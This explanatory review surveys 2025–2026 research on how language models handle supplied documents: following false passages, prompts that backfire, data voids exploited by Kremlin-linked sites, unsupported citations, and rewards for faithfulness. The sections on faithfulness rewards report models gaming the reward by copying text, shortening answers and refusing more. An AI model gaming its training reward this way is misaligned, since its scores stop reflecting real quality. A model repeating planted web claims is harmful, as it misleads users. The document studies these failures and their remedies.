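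*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested only facts that the models knew. The researchers kept 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote documents arguing for a plausible wrong answer. The five models took a multiple-choice test that used these documents and two older benchmarks. Most answers followed the document on every set of questions except FaithEval's. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from their own knowledge most often.

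Only about a third of the replies mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the reply, so a user who saw only the reply would have missed some of these conflicts. Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from the document. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible errors but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

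Sources with something to gain can mislead even very capable models. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Fable 5.1, on judging sales leads. In 31 cases that contained a contradiction, a persuasive pitch misled each model at least 87% of the time. A procedure meant to ground the decision in evidence corrected 81% to 90% of the cases, which suggests that the models had the information they needed but weighed it badly.

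### Why telling a model to check may backfire

One safeguard is to tell the model to check the passage before using it. Lai and Huang tested this on 3,629 questions about dated news events, each with a true passage, a false one and one that lacked the answer. In their basic prompt, they told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if the two conflicted. In their "verify" prompt, they told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from the passage or abstain.

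The table shows how often each model gave the false passage's answer, first with the basic prompt and then with the verify prompt.

| Model | Events before training ended | Events after training ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.0% → 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 80.5% → 94.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 94.1% → 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 93.4% → 89.0% |
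| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 88.8% → 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | 71.6% → 60.9% |

On older events, the verify prompt made every model more likely to repeat the false answer. For example, when a false passage said that Joe Biden had nominated Julian Castro as health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini still gave the correct name with the basic prompt but answered Castro with the verify prompt. The verify prompt also lowered accuracy when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained more.

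The verify prompt tells the model to check the passage and to prioritize it, and the second instruction seems to cause the false answers. On a subset of the newer events, telling models to prioritize the passage without any check raised the rate of false answers, and adding the check lowered it. A false passage that reads smoothly will pass a check for coherence, and the prompt then doesn't allow the model to give the answer it learned in training.

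A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and told models to prioritize their own knowledge, restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers about older events that the verify prompt had displaced. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point. A warning like this can't help much with a quarter that ended after training, because the model has no remembered figure to prioritize. In the second column of the table, most models repeated a false claim about a recent event around 90% of the time, which suggests how likely the analyst is to get a wrong figure when the source is wrong.

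Making the model spell out the conflict can also help. Chen, Qian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was 63.0% accurate when given documents altered using another prompt. Its accuracy rose to 73.5% when it was told to override anything that contradicted established facts, and to 78.1% when it had to write down the document's answer and its own, compare them, and identify the disputed claim before choosing. Even the altered documents improved its accuracy, which was 44.7% with no documents.

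A model can also fail by being too suspicious of its sources. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that when documents contained claims that conflicted with Claude Sonnet's views, the model did not report about a third of those claims as written. When it reasoned first, only 10.3% of its replies were faithful, and it often treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment. It also distrusted some claims that were surprising but correct. An analyst reading a rival's optimistic forecast needs to know what the forecast is, even if the model doubts it.

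### Old sources and sources that disagree

An outdated document may have been accurate when it was written. If the analyst's system supplies last year's filing without its date, a faithful summary will present last year's revenue as current, because the figure alone doesn't show which year it covers.

The opposite problem arises when the document is current and the model's memory is out of date. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text is least likely to override a model's memory of facts that change over time. Those are the facts for which people most need supplied data. Completely new events are easier because the model has no old answer that conflicts with the text. With the basic prompt and a true passage, the models that Lai and Huang tested correctly answered 72% to 87% of questions about such events.

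No fixed rule about whether to trust a document or the model's memory will work for every question. Suppose the document is right with probability r, the model's memory is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the document is more likely to be right whenever r is greater than m. The model should therefore trust almost any filing over its memory of last quarter's revenue, where m is close to zero, but it should not trust a page that names Lyon as the capital of France, because m is close to 1 for that question.

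*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues for using a prior of this kind instead of a rule. When the context contained a wrong fact, its Qwen-based system beat a plain reader by 76 to 96 points. But the system sometimes relied on outdated memory instead of a current source. The paper also found no support for using the model's knowledge to correct databases that another language model had extracted from text.

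Injected data can also be wrong, because databases contain errors. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites a count of 76.5 million statements removed from Wikidata, a large public database, and another 10 million marked as deprecated. Not all of these were necessarily false, but a system that fetched one before its removal would have treated it as a record.

Supplying several documents may help when one of them is wrong. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents to each question, models followed the wrong one less often, but their overall accuracy also fell. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier research which found that models tend to favour the document that matches their memory when documents disagree. So a model can still repeat a mistaken memory even when the correct source is in the prompt.

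### Unreliable pages in open web search

A company can control what goes into its own collection of filings, but a chatbot that searches the web can retrieve false pages that people publish to mislead it. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from a network of Kremlin-linked sites in 33% of answers to relevant prompts.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Misinformation Review, found much less of this. On April 22, 2025, the researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Britain and Switzerland with 13 prompts based on false Kremlin-linked claims. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited the network's sites. Only four of those 34 used the citations to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or linked the sites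 to disinformation, but about a third of the rest presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

Almost all the citations came in response to narrow prompts that closely matched stories on those sites, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers attribute this to *data voids*, topics that reliable outlets barely cover, so a search returns little else. NewsGuard's prompts were also often obscure, which could explain much of its higher figure.

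The two explanations overlap more than the study's title suggests. Someone planting false pages would do best to choose subjects that nobody else covers, and the researchers acknowledge that people may create some data voids deliberately. The audit is small and its chatbots are old, but its practical point that the risk is highest when good sources are scarce still seems sound. The researchers recommend warnings on searches that fall into a data void and more support for reliable reporting on neglected subjects.

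### Real citations that do not support the claim

A citation can lead to a real, accurate document that doesn't support the sentence it follows. This error may be harder to catch than an invented source, because a reader who checks only that the document exists will miss it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in web search, medicine and law that found claims their sources didn't support. The legal study, by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, examined leading AI research tools sold to lawyers, who can get into serious trouble by citing a case for something it didn't decide.

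Deployed systems have had related problems. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes that chatbots' answers often contradict the sources they cite. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites a 2024 test in which industry systems with search access answered only 63% of questions without hallucinating. Neither claim covers current products, which are probably better.

Models make unsupported claims much more often in sentences they write in their own words than in sentences they copy from the source. Pham and colleagues used human labels from RAGTruth, the collection of answers used in the earlier repair test, and found that 12.2% of the sentences models wrote themselves lacked support, compared with 1.9% of copied sentences.

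### How a faithfulness reward can be gamed

This difference creates a problem when developers reward faithfulness in training. A common reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the passages. If s_c is the share of copied sentences that have support, s_a is the same share for sentences the model writes itself, and ρ is the proportion of the answer that is copied, the reward is

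R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

With the human labels above, s_c is 98.1% and s_a is 87.8%, so the average reward would be about 0.98 for an answer made up entirely of copied sentences and about 0.88 for an answer with none. The model can therefore raise its reward by copying more, without getting better at writing accurate sentences.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO, the method that TruthRL also builds on. On ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100. Copied text rose from 38.8% to 72.8% of the answer, and the average length fell from 74 words to 14. The answers scored as more faithful but were less informative, as the share of expected short answers that appeared in them fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

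Penalties did not solve the problem. When the researchers penalized the model for straying from its original behavior, copying stayed at about 39%, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7% and the answers became shorter and less informative. When they penalized copying directly, it fell to 11.8%, but the model refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward had a similar problem when its penalty for straying was too weak.

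GRPO makes this worse by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces copied or empty sentences in answers that score well and discourages sound sentences in answers that score badly.

### Crediting one sentence at a time

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose gives each sentence its own credit:

credit = (not copied) × (not empty) × (strength of support)

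The first factor is 0 if at least half the sentence's words are in runs of five or more words that appear exactly in the passages, and 1 otherwise. The second is 0 if the checker would accept the sentence from the question alone, as it would accept "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The third depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence. It is 0 if p is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, which gives about 0.58 when p is 0.75 and 1 when p is 1.

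Training then compares each sentence's credit with the average across all sentences in the eight answers sampled for that question. In one example, an answer contained a supported sentence in the model's own words, a copied sentence and an empty one. Ordinary GRPO gave all three an advantage of +0.5. The new method gave the first +1.0 and the other two −1.0.

After training, the share of the models' own sentences that were unsupported fell by a median of 38% across four models and five question sets, and the number that were supported rose by a median of 46%. Qwen3.5-9B copied less than before, wrote slightly longer answers and rarely refused. Human annotators checked sentences from Llama 3.1 8B on one question set and found that 33.2% were unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

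The method has some gaps. It counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing. The trained models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain the answer, and in those cases a judge preferred the original model's refusal. For a revenue figure or a table of flights, a sentence that repeats the record exactly serves the reader better than an original one. All the tests used models of at most 9 billion parameters.

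### Rewarding use of the evidence

Two other methods reward a model for relying on its sources, but also for being correct. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, measure how much an answer depends on a document by removing the document:

contribution = ln P(answer | all documents) − ln P(answer | all but the key document)

If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.8 with the key document and 0.1 without it, the document's contribution is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the probability is 0.8 either way, the contribution is zero because the document made no difference. The reward divides this contribution by the square root of the answer's length. Without that step, the model learned to write long, repetitive answers, whereas rewarding the share of supported sentences had the opposite effect.

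This reward alone would favour answers that Tan and colleagues call "faithfully wrong", in which the model accurately repeats a document's error. They therefore multiply the reward by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it isn't. Qwen3-8B scored 89.4% on a test of faithfulness after training with the combined reward, compared with 84.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents VERITAS, a method for training search agents. The reward includes a small bonus when the agent's reasoning properly uses what it has just retrieved. A second, optional bonus rewards final answers that follow from the reasoning, but the first bonus worked better alone.

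The table compares each method with the same kind of training aimed only at correct answers. The faithfulness columns measure different things, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Faithfulness, correctness only | Faithfulness, both rewards | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-RAG (Qwen3-8B) | 86.7% | 89.4% | 83.6% | 85.0% |
| VERITAS (Qwen2.5-7B) | 60.8% | 69.7% | 43.1% | 44.7% |

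Both methods improved accuracy slightly as well as faithfulness, so improving one need not reduce the other. But the timing of the reward mattered for VERITAS. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded faithfulness from the start, faithfulness rose to 76.6% but accuracy reached only 43.3%. They think the agent gamed the reward before it had learned to search well, so they trained for correctness first and phased in the faithfulness reward later. They also measured faithfulness with the same judge that supplied the reward, which may inflate the faithfulness scores.

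Neither method solves the problem of wrong documents. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can penalize a model for a correct answer that contradicts a mistaken source. Multiplying by correctness means the model earns nothing for repeating the mistake, but a correct answer from memory still earns little because it doesn't depend on the document. If the answer key came from the same mistaken source, a model that repeated the mistake would earn the full reward.

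### Finding and correcting the error

Supporters of supplying data can reply that an error in a document is at least visible. If the analyst's summary gives the wrong revenue, the analyst can trace the figure to a filing or database record and correct it there for every later request. An error in the model's weights is much harder to trace and correct.

Answers from memory can also hide disagreement between sources. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions that real sources answer differently. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's birthday as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. Without documents, the best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. A reader who gets a single date has no reason to suspect a dispute. A reader with both pages can compare them, but Pan and colleagues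 didn't test whether models would report the disagreement when given both pages.

This is a good argument for supplying data, but it depends on somebody checking the sources. Few readers will open every one, and the results from Luo and colleagues suggest that models won't reliably warn them about errors, especially plausible ones. The analyst is better placed than most, because a company's revenue appears in an official filing that others also read. A false claim on an obscure web page may stay there for years, and each chatbot that retrieves it can repeat it faithfully.
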